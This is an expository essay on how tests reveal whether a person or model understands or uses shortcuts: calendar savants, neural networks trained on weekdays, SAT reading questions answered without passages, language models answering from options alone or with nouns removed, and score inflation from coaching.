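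They also asked FB for the dates of Easter. Easter depends on the phases of the moon as well as the calendar, so neither the 14 layouts nor the 28-year rule will produce its date. FB gave the right date for 19 of 21 past Easters. He missed 1987 and 1988, and said he had been too young then. He gave no dates for the 21 future Easters, saying it was impossible for him to answer. Easter is a good test because someone who has memorized past dates can still answer, but a savant's usual rules don't help.

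FB's memories also appear genuine. Two years after the first test, the researchers asked him again about 45 dates for which he had mentioned an event, and he described the same event for 35 of them. Five of the other answers described an event from a few days before or after.

Dubischar-Krivec, Neumann and colleagues (2008), in *Calendar calculating in savants with autism and healthy calendar calculators*, found signs of the same division when they compared three autistic savants with three people without autism who could also calculate dates. The savants were faster and more accurate for dates in the past 50 years, but the researchers found no difference for the next 50. They suggest that the savants used memory for past and present dates, while the other three used the calendar's regularities throughout. With only three people in each group, however, the test could easily have missed a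 real difference for future dates.

FB, then, remembers the answers for dates in 1996 but calculates them for dates in 2016. A tester who asked him only about past dates, or only about future ones, would wrongly conclude that he used the same method for all dates.

### Wrong answers

Iavarone, Patruno and colleagues (2007), in *Error Pattern in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, tested L.E., an autistic 18-year-old who could explain little about how the calendar works. He too was slower and less accurate for more distant dates, and most of his wrong answers were off by one weekday. If he had been guessing, only a third of them would have been, since two of the six wrong weekdays are next to the right one.

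Iavarone and colleagues took this as a sign that L.E. was calculating without being aware of the steps. Forgetting a leap day or miscounting by one shifts an answer by one weekday, but so does picturing a calendar page and reading the neighbouring column. The dates on which the errors fell would be more useful evidence. A savant who forgets the leap day in the year being asked about will go wrong only on dates from March onwards in leap years, and it is hard to see why someone reading from a mental picture would make errors in that pattern.

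RN scored 58% for May, June and July and 85% for the other months. No ordinary method of calculation is harder for those three months than for August, so it seems more likely that he had not learned those calendar pages properly than that he miscalculated.

### Reversed questions and unnamed years

A tester can reverse the question by asking in which years 1 March falls on a Wednesday. The schoolgirl's method gives the weekday for a known date, so she would have to try one year after another. A savant who has grouped the years by calendar layout can recall the matching years without checking each one. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes savants who list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they name the weekday of 31 July 1914.

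Someone who can answer calendar questions in both directions does not necessarily understand the calendar better than someone who can't. Cowan and O'Connor tested a professor of mathematics who had devised his own method as a teenager. According to Budge, he was faster on twentieth-century dates than all but one of six savants, and he beat the fastest savant on the years 2079 to 2099. But he struggled to name the years in which 1 March is a Wednesday, while the abler savants listed them in order. A mathematician who invents a method presumably knows why it works, so his trouble with the reversed question shows that he had not stored the years in a list, not that he lacked understanding.

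Success on both ordinary and reversed questions doesn't reveal a savant's method either. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) describes FC, an autistic man who correctly answered 18 of 20 ordinary questions and 16 of 20 reversed ones. He said that he thought of the days as musical notes, with C for Monday, D for Tuesday and so on up to B for Sunday. Note names on a piano repeat every seven white keys, so the next C is the following Monday.

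Kennedy and Squire's most revealing questions left out the year. They would say, for example, that 22 January was a Wednesday and 5 October a Sunday, then ask what day 6 June was. Of the 14 calendar layouts, only that of a non-leap year beginning on a Wednesday, such as 1969, fits both clues, and it makes 6 June a Friday. DG got 78 of 79 such questions right, while RN got 11 of 60, no better than guessing.

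Each savant also saw a single month from a year he did not know, such as May 2063, and answered questions about dates in other months. DG scored 14% before he saw the page and 94% after looking at it for one second. RN looked for 10 to 30 seconds and got only 7 of 20 right.

DG and RN had seemed about equally good at ordinary calendar questions, scoring 82% and 78%. RN had an average IQ and was better at arithmetic than nine in ten people, while DG had an IQ of 52 and was in the bottom tenth for arithmetic. From these results, a tester would not have expected that DG could recognize a whole year from two clues and RN could not.

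This still doesn't show that DG understood the calendar. Someone who has memorized 14 pages well can find the one that fits without knowing why there are 14. The researchers did once give him two clues that no year could satisfy. He hesitated for an unusually long time, and when they asked whether such a year was possible, he decided that it was not. His answer would be stronger evidence of understanding if they hadn't prompted him and had asked more than one such question.

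### Memory for dates, words and music

If savants simply had extraordinary memories, they should remember other things well too. Heavey, Pring and Hermelin found in 1999 that calendar savants remembered words no better than people of similar ability who lacked the skill, but were better at remembering lists of years. DG learned dates and clock times better than three children his age, but was worse at learning sentences and numbers. RN did better than his three comparison adults on all four, so a good general memory may have helped him.

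Heavey and colleagues (2012) studied what made some dates easier to remember than others. They showed savants lists of dates or years and told them not to work out the weekdays of any full dates. They then talked to the savants for a minute before asking them to recall as many items as they could. In some lists, the items shared a hidden connection.

The savants recalled 5.9 of eight dates on average when all eight fell on the same weekday, and 3.9 when they did not. They also remembered leap years better than ordinary years. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which one list contained dates 28 years apart, such as 6 August in 1913, 1941 and 1969. Seven savants recalled 6.3 of eight dates from this list, compared with 4.0 when the gap was 11 years and 4.1 when it was 17. Heavey and colleagues made the dates in each half of every list share a weekday, so noticing a shared weekday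 cannot explain the better recall of the 28-year list.

A list of Easter Sundays gave no such advantage. The savants recalled 4.8 of eight Easters and 4.4 of eight other Sundays, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers told them that the next list would also be Easters, they recalled 6.8. That list always came last, though, so practice may have helped.

Heavey and colleagues conclude that savants store dates in a network that reflects the structure of the calendar, and store events such as Easter separately. They compare this to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules. Most of the savants they studied could not say what connected the dates in a list. They suggest that such a network could develop as a child learns one date after another and the regularities gradually emerge from the stored examples. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' model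 first learned names by rote and only later began to use them.

The results show that these savants' memories were more organized than a plain list of dates and weekdays, but not that a savant uses the connections between dates to answer a question. Someone who had memorized which years share the same calendar layout would also find dates 28 years apart easy to remember, without adding 28. The study also had no comparison group, because people without the skill recall so few dates that their scores would have been close to zero.

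Similarly, a musical savant remembered tonal music better than atonal music, according to a 1985 report by Sloboda, Hermelin and O'Connor cited by Heavey and colleagues. Tonal music is organized around a home note and follows familiar patterns of chords, while atonal music avoids both. A tape recorder would store both kinds equally well, so a person who remembers one much better than the other must be using what he knows about how music usually goes.

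Comparing orderly and disorderly material of the same length also works for other kinds of memory, and a performer's mistakes can provide more evidence. A pianist who forgets a note and plays another from the same chord has remembered the harmony and is partly rebuilding the piece, like the fluent speaker who hears "live" and repeats "lives". A pianist who has stored only a sequence of finger movements is more likely to stop or to play something that does not fit.

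### Networks that learned the calendar

In 1990 Dennis Norris tried to build an artificial savant by training a neural network on dates paired with their weekdays. The network, a program made of simple connected units, was a far smaller relative of today's language models. According to *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, by Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, it learned the dates in its training set but could not work out the weekdays of new ones.

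The calendar is hard for a neural network to learn because no single part of a date helps predict the weekday. Knowing only that a date is in July, or only that it is the 20th, or only that the year is 1969, leaves every weekday about equally likely. A network normally starts by learning weak connections between parts of a question and the answer, then builds on them. Here it finds none, but it can still reduce its errors by fitting the particular examples it has seen, which is called overfitting.

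Norris then split the task into three simpler steps and trained a separate network on each. The combined system was nearly perfect on the training dates and more than 90% accurate on new ones. He concluded that it had succeeded only because a human had specified the steps.

Its remaining errors were almost all in January and February of leap years. A tester should expect this from a system that adds one fixed number for the year and another for the month. The number for a leap year includes the leap day, but in January and February that day has not happened yet, so the answer comes out one weekday late. The schoolgirl's steps produce the same errors unless her teacher told her to subtract one for those months. Only about 4% of dates are in January or February of a leap year, so a system could get every one of them wrong and still score 96%.

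Weijters and colleagues showed that a network could learn the task without being given the steps. They trained three kinds of network on 3,653 dates, a fifth of those between 1950 and 1999, and tested them on other dates from the same period. Their standard network got 71.2% of the new dates right, far better than the 14% expected from guessing. It got 79.2% of the training dates right, so unlike Norris's first network, it had not memorized all its examples.

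The second network used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the strength of every connection towards zero during training, so strong connections tend to last only if they help with many examples. Its accuracy came close to that of Norris's three-part system. The third network also grouped dates by the activity they produced inside it, and training pushed dates with the same weekday towards similar activity. It did better still on new dates. Both of these networks had 25 units in their middle layer, compared with 12 in the standard one, though Weijters and colleagues had chosen 12 because it worked best for the standard network in trial runs.

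Changing the training method, but not the kind of examples, therefore turned a poor calendar calculator into a good one. This weakens any argument that a certain type of network can only memorize. But the test was less demanding than it sounds. The training set included about six dates from every month of the 50 years, so a person who knew that weeks have seven days could have filled in the rest by counting. The networks also had a separate input for each year from 1950 to 1999 and none for 2000, so nobody could test them on a date outside the range they had practised, which was the test that exposed RN.

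Weijters and colleagues looked inside a network of the third kind that had learned a different task, deciding whether a row of 12 ones and zeros contains an even number of ones, and found that it kept a simple running total. They looked for a similarly simple method in the network that had learned dates but did not find one, so it remained unclear how that network computed the weekday, even though its answers were good.

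### Reasoning length as a substitute for response time

Researchers time savants because they cannot see the steps of their calculations. Timing a language model reveals little, because the delay depends partly on how busy the servers are, and the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether the question is easy or hard. For models that reason in writing, the obvious substitute is the amount they write before they answer.

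Suppose a model gives the weekday of 20 July 1969 at once but writes ten lines before it answers for 20 July 1931. Many pages about the Moon landing mention that it was a Sunday, so the model probably remembered the first answer. The ten lines are harder to interpret, for the same reason as the slow answers in O'Connor and Hermelin's study. The model may have needed more steps to work out the answer, or it may have half-remembered it and used the lines to check.

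Length also has problems that response time does not. Developers can train a model to write more or less, so a long answer may reflect that training. A model may recognize a date and still write out a full calculation because the question looks like a school exercise. A model that can run programs can find the weekday of any date with two lines of code, so the length will be the same for 1969 as for the year 820,000. A tester should turn such tools off and compare questions only within one model, under the same settings.

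The pairs of dates that De Marco and colleagues gave FB would be more informative than a simple comparison of near and distant years. A tester could ask a model about 10 May 2131 and then 10 May 2136, and compare how much it writes with how much it writes for two unrelated dates. If the second answer is shorter only when the dates are related, the model is using the connection between them. However, the first answer is still in the model's context, which makes the connection easy to notice. The test would therefore show that the model can use the rule when prompted, but not whether it does so when given a single date.

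Another option is to forbid written steps and see which answers remain correct. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it, even though the model has so little room to compute. Weijters and colleagues trained networks that had a single middle layer and wrote nothing down, and the best of them could still name the weekday of dates they had never seen.

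## Can a person or a model pass a reading test without understanding the passage?

Researchers chose test dates carefully and so learned how calendar savants reach their answers. Another approach, the missing-input test, removes information that an honest answer needs. In a reading exam, the obvious thing to remove is the passage. People who depend on it should then score no better than chance, which is 20% with five options per question. If test-takers score much higher, some of their marks on the ordinary exam may not depend on the passage either.

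### The SAT without its passages

The SAT is an exam that many American universities use in admissions. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, in which students scored well above chance on the exam's reading questions without seeing the passages. *Chapter 6*, part of the answer key to a statistics textbook, gives scores for 45 students from the study. The 28 who had no passages averaged 46.6%, and the 17 who had them averaged 69.6%. Guessing would give 20%, so the students without passages beat chance by 26.6 points, a little more than half the 49.6-point margin of the students with them. The scores of the 28 were so close together that probably none of them did as badly as a guesser.

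When students answered the questions without the passages, those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard in the real exam tended to be hard here too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A good reader is probably also good at working out what a missing passage was about, so scores with and without the passage would rise together even if everyone relied on the passage in the real exam. The experiment shows what students can do without the passage, but they may answer differently when they have it.

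Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, objected on similar grounds. They tried to predict how hard each question was from 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. The passage features accounted for much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while the question features accounted for little. If students mostly ignored the passages, the passage features should have made little difference. Freedle and Kostin accepted that students could answer many questions without reading the passages, but thought it unlikely that they did so in an exam.

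Their analysis has a weakness too. A passage on an obscure subject is harder to read, and questions about it are also harder to answer by guessing. Features of the passage could therefore predict how hard the questions are even for students who never saw it.

Katz's side replied in 1995 with *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, which put most weight on the high correlation between scores with and without passages. Katz and Lautenschlager also argued that year, according to Sorrells and Britton's *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, that students without the passage favoured the right answer over the wrong ones on more than 60% of the questions. A well-written wrong answer should look at least as plausible as the right one to someone who has not read the passage.

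The two sides were partly answering different questions. Freedle and Kostin wanted to know why some test questions are harder than others, while Katz and colleagues wanted to know how many marks a student could get without reading the passage. The passage can matter a great deal to how hard a question is, even if students can get about half of the above-chance marks without reading it.

Freedle and Kostin said better evidence would come from checking whether high scorers end up with a coherent picture of the passage. Sorrells and Britton's 1997 study came close to this. They had 347 Air Force recruits read 16 passages, eight of them from the SAT, and judge how the main ideas in each were related. They compared these judgments with those of two experts who had read the same passage. This judgment task and the multiple-choice questions measured very similar abilities, which supports Freedle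 and Kostin. But a recruit who already knew the subject could have agreed with the experts without learning anything from the passage. The experts got only 83% of the SAT questions right, so a wrong answer is not good evidence of poor comprehension either.

### How students managed it

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave students questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, but without the passages, and asked what strategies they had used to answer them. The students came from eight secondary schools and had strong verbal skills. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that 350 students took part. They did better than chance but worse than a group of 10,000 who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Since the 350 were probably better readers than the 10,000, the gap may understate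 how much the passages helped.

The students most often said they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions, or had used the whole set of questions and answers to reconstruct the theme of the passage. These strategies also worked best. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) found that students guessed more successfully when a missing passage had more questions. They argued that people look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and that the exam was therefore probably a valid test of reading.

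In 1999, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* used two versions of the revised exam and again found scores far above chance without the passages. It was more critical of the test, classing more than 60% of the questions as flawed. The standard that Katz and Lautenschlager applied in 1995 counts a question as flawed if more students choose the right answer than any single wrong one. A question that only 30% of students get right without the passage could therefore count as flawed, so the 60% figure does not mean that students could answer 60% of the questions without reading.

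The current digital SAT has largely removed the students' best strategy, which was to reason from other questions about the same passage. College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* explains that each short passage now comes with a single question. Students can still use what they know about the subject and compare the answer options.

### Knowledge, reasoning and tricks

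Suppose a missing passage is about farming in Provence, and a question asks why growers abandoned their olive groves after 1709. The right answer is "The cold had killed most of the trees, and new ones would take years to bear fruit."

Someone who has read about the terrible winter of 1709 may choose the correct answer from background knowledge. This is a flaw in the test, because two people who read equally well will get different marks if only one has studied French history. But it is little evidence that the person who knows the history reads poorly. Sorrells and Britton point out that reading partly consists of connecting a text to what one already knows, so a reading test that made no use of knowledge might not be a good one.

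Another student works out the answer from the next question, which mentions "villages hit by the frost". Sorrells and Britton call such hints cross-talk, and cite an estimate that it affected a quarter of SAT questions. This is also a fault in the test, since the student earned the mark without the passage. But she read several questions, inferred what they had in common and checked an answer against it. Her mark doesn't show that she understood the passage, though it is fair evidence that she could have.

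A third student picks the answer because it is the longest. He has learned that exam writers often need extra words to make the right answer strictly correct. SAT coaching courses teach tricks like this. The exam writer is at fault for leaving the clue, but the student deserves no credit for reading, because a person who knew no English could pick the longest option. The student may still be an excellent reader who was short of time.

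A score earned without the passages mixes all three. To separate them, a tester could present each question alone, to remove hints from other questions, and make the options equal in length and style. Any remaining success would come mostly from knowledge or the meaning of the options.

### Reading aloud without following the meaning

A missing-input test cannot detect a reader who reads every word of the passage without understanding it. Hyperlexic children can come close to this, because they read words aloud far better than they understand them, often from a very young age. Many are autistic. They resemble the Qur'an reciters who know no Arabic, except that they are usually reading the language they speak.

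English spelling usually gives enough information to pronounce a word without knowing what it means. Some homographs are exceptions because their pronunciation depends on their meaning. For example, "tear" is pronounced one way when it is in someone's eye and another when it is in a dress. In 1983 the psychologists Uta Frith and Maggie Snowling used such words to test autistic and dyslexic children. The autistic children tended to give the more common pronunciation whatever the sentence was about. The dyslexic children had more trouble sounding out words but made better use of the meaning. In later work, Frith and Snowling found that hyperlexic children with stronger language skills could also use the context, so skill at reading aloud does not always come with poor comprehension.

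The homograph test is useful because the child does not have to explain or answer anything. But passing it requires very little understanding. A reader can pronounce "tear" correctly just by associating it with "eye" or "dress", and so can the software that reads web pages aloud. "He put his eye to the tear and looked into the tent" would be harder, because "eye" suggests the wrong pronunciation.

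### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

Most language models read and write text without pronouncing it, so researchers have relied more on removing parts of the test. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5%, on a benchmark that asks which of four endings most sensibly continues a description. People had written the correct endings and a computer program had written the wrong ones, so a model could succeed by picking the ending that sounded human.

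Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the answers. They showed each question with the right answer repeated in all four positions, or with the options left blank, and asked for a letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline. It is therefore unlikely that they relied on memorized letters, but the test would not have detected a model that remembered the right option's wording but not its position.

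Some models seemed to work out the question from the answer options. The researchers had one model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 cases, the model wrote a question that made sense and chose the right option. In 42% of those cases, its question meant the same as the original.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models, testing each with and without written reasoning before the answer. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, answered 55.7% of school science questions correctly from the options alone. Written reasoning usually raised scores on complete questions but helped in only 15 of 36 comparisons when the question was missing.

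The reasoning also showed how the models might be choosing their answers. In one example, the question was hidden and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen, which is the same sort of trick as picking the longest option. The answer was correct, because the question asked what could demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got it wrong.

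More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question, much as Powers and Wilson's students reconstructed a passage. When a model guessed at a question on the school science benchmark, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. Some difference is inevitable, since a model that guesses the question correctly will usually answer it correctly. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, these results make it hard to treat every correct answer chosen without seeing the question as a trick.

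Other benchmarks have more serious problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a test about images when the model saw only the answer options, although each question had ten. Accuracy from the options alone was 61% on a model-written version of a well-known exam benchmark. As with the SAT, a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it has the whole question.

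*BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding faulty questions. Models did much better on complete questions if they could also answer them from the options alone. But they did slightly worse on the questions that the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts than on the others. Models may be able to answer many questions from the options alone because the questions are easy, not because they contain shortcuts.

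### Removing the nouns

A tester can also damage the text instead of removing a whole part of it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) does this to pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For example, "The museum sold two paintings in March" makes "The museum has never sold a painting" false.

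Without nouns, this pair becomes "The sold two in" and "The has never sold a". In earlier studies, people found many such pairs difficult or impossible to judge, but models still did well. The models might have memorized the pairs from their training data or used a clue that remained, such as the word "never". MNLI, the best-known collection of these pairs, has negation in so many of its false hypotheses that "never" is a useful hint even without the premise.

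Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models and so left fewer such clues. They tested eight language models and several older, smaller ones trained specifically for the task. To compare systems that started from different scores, they calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

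R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c), where s_pert is the score on damaged text, s_clean is the score on normal text and c is the score from guessing. An R of 100 means the damage made no difference to the score, and 0 means the system did no better than guessing on the damaged text. RoBERTa, an older model, got 87.8% on normal MNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33.3% and R is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72. The same calculation gives 54 for the students in Katz's study.

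Raw scores can make R misleadingly low, because damaged text often pushes a model towards one answer. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs. Measured by raw score, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. The researchers subtracted the model's average preference for each answer before choosing the highest-scoring one, which raised R to 49%. They could make this correction only for models that gave a score for each answer.

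Without nouns, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Two versions of OLMo 3, one more than four times as large as the other, kept 70% and 68% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning models may therefore behave differently, but the evidence comes from one model and 400 pairs from each task.

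### Had the models seen the pairs before?

MNLI has been online for years, so models might do well on it because they have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of contamination in three ways.

Researchers first hid a word in each pair of sentences and asked a model to fill it in. The model succeeded surprisingly often, but it could copy many of the words from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the pair, its success rate fell to between 23% and 35% on the two-sentence tasks. The model recovered words from ANLI about as often as from MNLI.

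The second check measured how much probability a model assigned to the rarest words in each text, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. For the larger OLMo 3, the two sets with the highest scores were from ANLI. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model was probably trained on the articles rather than on the test.

For the third check, the researchers searched the public training data of an earlier version of OLMo for 13-word sequences from the pairs. They found premises from about 72% of the pairs in the first two parts of ANLI, but only 21% in MNLI. Longer hypotheses from either collection rarely appeared. If familiarity with the text helped a model compensate for missing nouns, the model should have done better on ANLI than on MNLI, but it did much worse.

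They also compared pairs whose premises appeared in the training data with pairs whose premises did not. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and about four would be expected to by chance. This is good evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and the researchers could not search the training data of the other models.

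The evidence for shortcuts came from a simple program that was given only the hypotheses and used words and word pairs that tend to predict the answer. It got 54% of MNLI right, compared with about 43% of ANLI. The researchers called the premise-hypothesis pairs it got right easy and the rest hard. When they removed nouns, the larger OLMo 3's accuracy fell 7.5 percentage points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", its accuracy fell more on easy pairs. We would expect both results from a model that relied on those removed words.

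Two other models showed the same pattern, but the remaining five did not show it consistently. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when the nouns were missing. It may have used clues that the simple program could not detect, or memorized some of MNLI.

### Pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memory of the test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs using sentences added to Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not in the experiment wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and others under instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers judged the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer. That left 368 pairs: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid its clues and 52 based on edits to Wikipedia articles.

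On the new pairs, all eight models kept more of their performance when the pairs were in MNLI's style than when they lacked its clues. This suggests that remembering the MNLI pairs doesn't explain why the models did well on damaged versions of them, since an advantage from memory should have disappeared on new pairs.

| Above-chance performance kept without nouns (%) | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, fewer clues |
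|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

Some of the gaps are small, but they are all in the same direction. When the researchers removed every word except nouns and verbs, the direction reversed in all seven models. The models then kept 42% to 59% on pairs in MNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the others.

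The new pairs have limitations. Most had only one volunteer's judgment, and the hypotheses without clues were longer, which could affect the comparison. The imitation was also stronger than the original, since the simple program got 65.5% of the new MNLI-style pairs right.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models cope with damaged MNLI by using shortcuts rather than memorization. For the new pairs, this rules out verbatim recall of the answers but not template use, because a model may have learned the clues from MNLI's practice examples, as RoBERTa did. Nwadike and colleagues would call such learning task contamination.

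The shortcuts also don't show that the models cannot understand the sentences. All eight models got between 93% and 98% right on undamaged new pairs without the clues. An MNLI score doesn't show whether a model compares the two sentences or spots the word "never".

The cause was probably different in a final experiment, which used BioASQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, each with passages of evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence and found that five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, on a measure that ignores any general preference for "yes". The wording of the questions gave few clues to the answers, so the models probably knew them already, like the student who had read about the winter of 1709. To check whether a model uses the evidence, a tester could rewrite it to support the opposite answer and see whether the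 model's answer changes.

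## How much of a coached score carries over to another test?

A student who takes a reading exam without its passages is still answering the kind of question she may have practised for months. To find out what the practice taught her, a tester can give her an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared her for. If a class has become much better at mathematics, its scores should rise on both tests. If they rise much more on the test the class practised for, some of the rise is probably score inflation, an increase in scores beyond the increase in ability.

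### How coaching raises scores

Coaching is teaching aimed at a particular test. Some of it teaches the subject itself, so a pupil who learns to add fractions for one exam can add them in any other.

Coaching can also shift time towards whatever the test covers. In the early 1990s, Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and mathematics in fifth. Brian Stecher and Sheila Barron found that teachers there spent more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. The fourth-graders presumably did learn more science, but parents couldn't tell from the science scores what had happened to their children's mathematics. The same can happen within a subject if a teacher drops the topics that are never tested.

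Other coaching, such as the advice to pick the longest option, exploits the format of the test. A pupil who notices that every graph in the exam slopes upwards, or memorizes a paragraph that fits most essay topics, will get little help from this on another test.

Trenkic and Hu (2021), in *Teaching to the test*, point out that practice with the format can also make a score more accurate, because an unfamiliar format can unsettle a candidate and hide what she knows. A rise of this kind may not show up on an audit test, even though the earlier, lower score was the misleading one.

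In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list score inflation, coaching, a narrower curriculum and cheating among the unintended consequences of judging schools by test scores. They also accept that evidence of a test's validity collected when little depended on the scores is inadequate once officials start using the test to judge schools.

### Calculating a carry-over ratio

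Two tests rarely use the same scale, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On many tests, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The carry-over ratio is:

carry-over ratio = gain on the audit test ÷ gain on the coached test

Both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose a year of coaching raises a school's average on the state exam from 500 to 560. If the standard deviation is 100, the gain is 0.6. On an audit test with a standard deviation of 10, the average rises from 50 to 52, a gain of 0.2. The ratio of the audit gain to the exam gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33.

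Children learn over a year, so some of both gains would have happened without coaching. If similar uncoached pupils gained 0.1 on each test, the coaching itself added 0.5 on the exam and 0.1 on the audit test, which means only a fifth of its effect carried over.

A ratio slightly below 1 doesn't necessarily mean inflation. Random errors spread scores out, so the same improvement looks smaller on a less reliable test. If the correlation between people's scores on two sittings is 0.8 for the coached test and 0.6 for the audit test, an improvement that carried over completely would give a ratio of about 0.87.

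A ratio of 1 would not prove understanding either, because the schoolgirl's procedure for naming weekdays would work equally well on any ordinary calendar test. An audit test can show that a score is inflated, but not whether the pupil earned the rest of it through understanding or by following a procedure.

### A test that a district had stopped using

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed American school district. The district had used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for it.

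Scores on both tests were grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 represented about a month of schooling.

| Median school's score | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests. They recovered by 1990, but only on the new test. The new test's national comparison sample was also more recent and stronger. When Koretz and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap between the two tests in 1990 grew to about six months.

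The 1986 and 1990 pupils probably each did about half a year better on whichever test their teachers expected. The 1986 pupils had been preparing for the old test, so their scores were probably inflated too. The 1990 pupils' lower score on the old test therefore does not mean that they knew less mathematics than the 1986 pupils.

Reading scores on the new test barely recovered, so there was little inflation to find. After the adjustment, the median school did about as well on either test in 1990. Nobody gave the old test in 1987, so the study cannot provide a carry-over ratio for the gains made after the switch.

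About 750 pupils took both tests. In mathematics, the median pupil in this group scored at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one.

Other pupils took a test that the researchers had written. It covered the same content as the new test but used less familiar kinds of question, some open-ended. Such questions may be harder for anyone, so the researchers used two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. One of those districts had low-stakes testing and the other did not use the new test. After this correction, pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading on the researchers' test.

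### State tests and a national test

The usual audit test for a whole American state is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It tests a sample of pupils, and the results have no direct consequences for them or their teachers.

Teachers across Kentucky could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars for raising scores on the state's own test, KIRIS, and schools that fell short could face outside intervention (Education Week, 1998). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the large gains that followed were real. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics scores rose about four times as much on KIRIS as on NAEP, so the carry-over ratio was about a quarter.

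Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflation. Kentucky based KIRIS on its own standards for what pupils should learn, yet in Education Week (2008) Koretz counts the state among the most serious cases. Even if every question is worth teaching, an exam can cover only a sample of a subject, and teachers who can predict the sample may neglect the rest.

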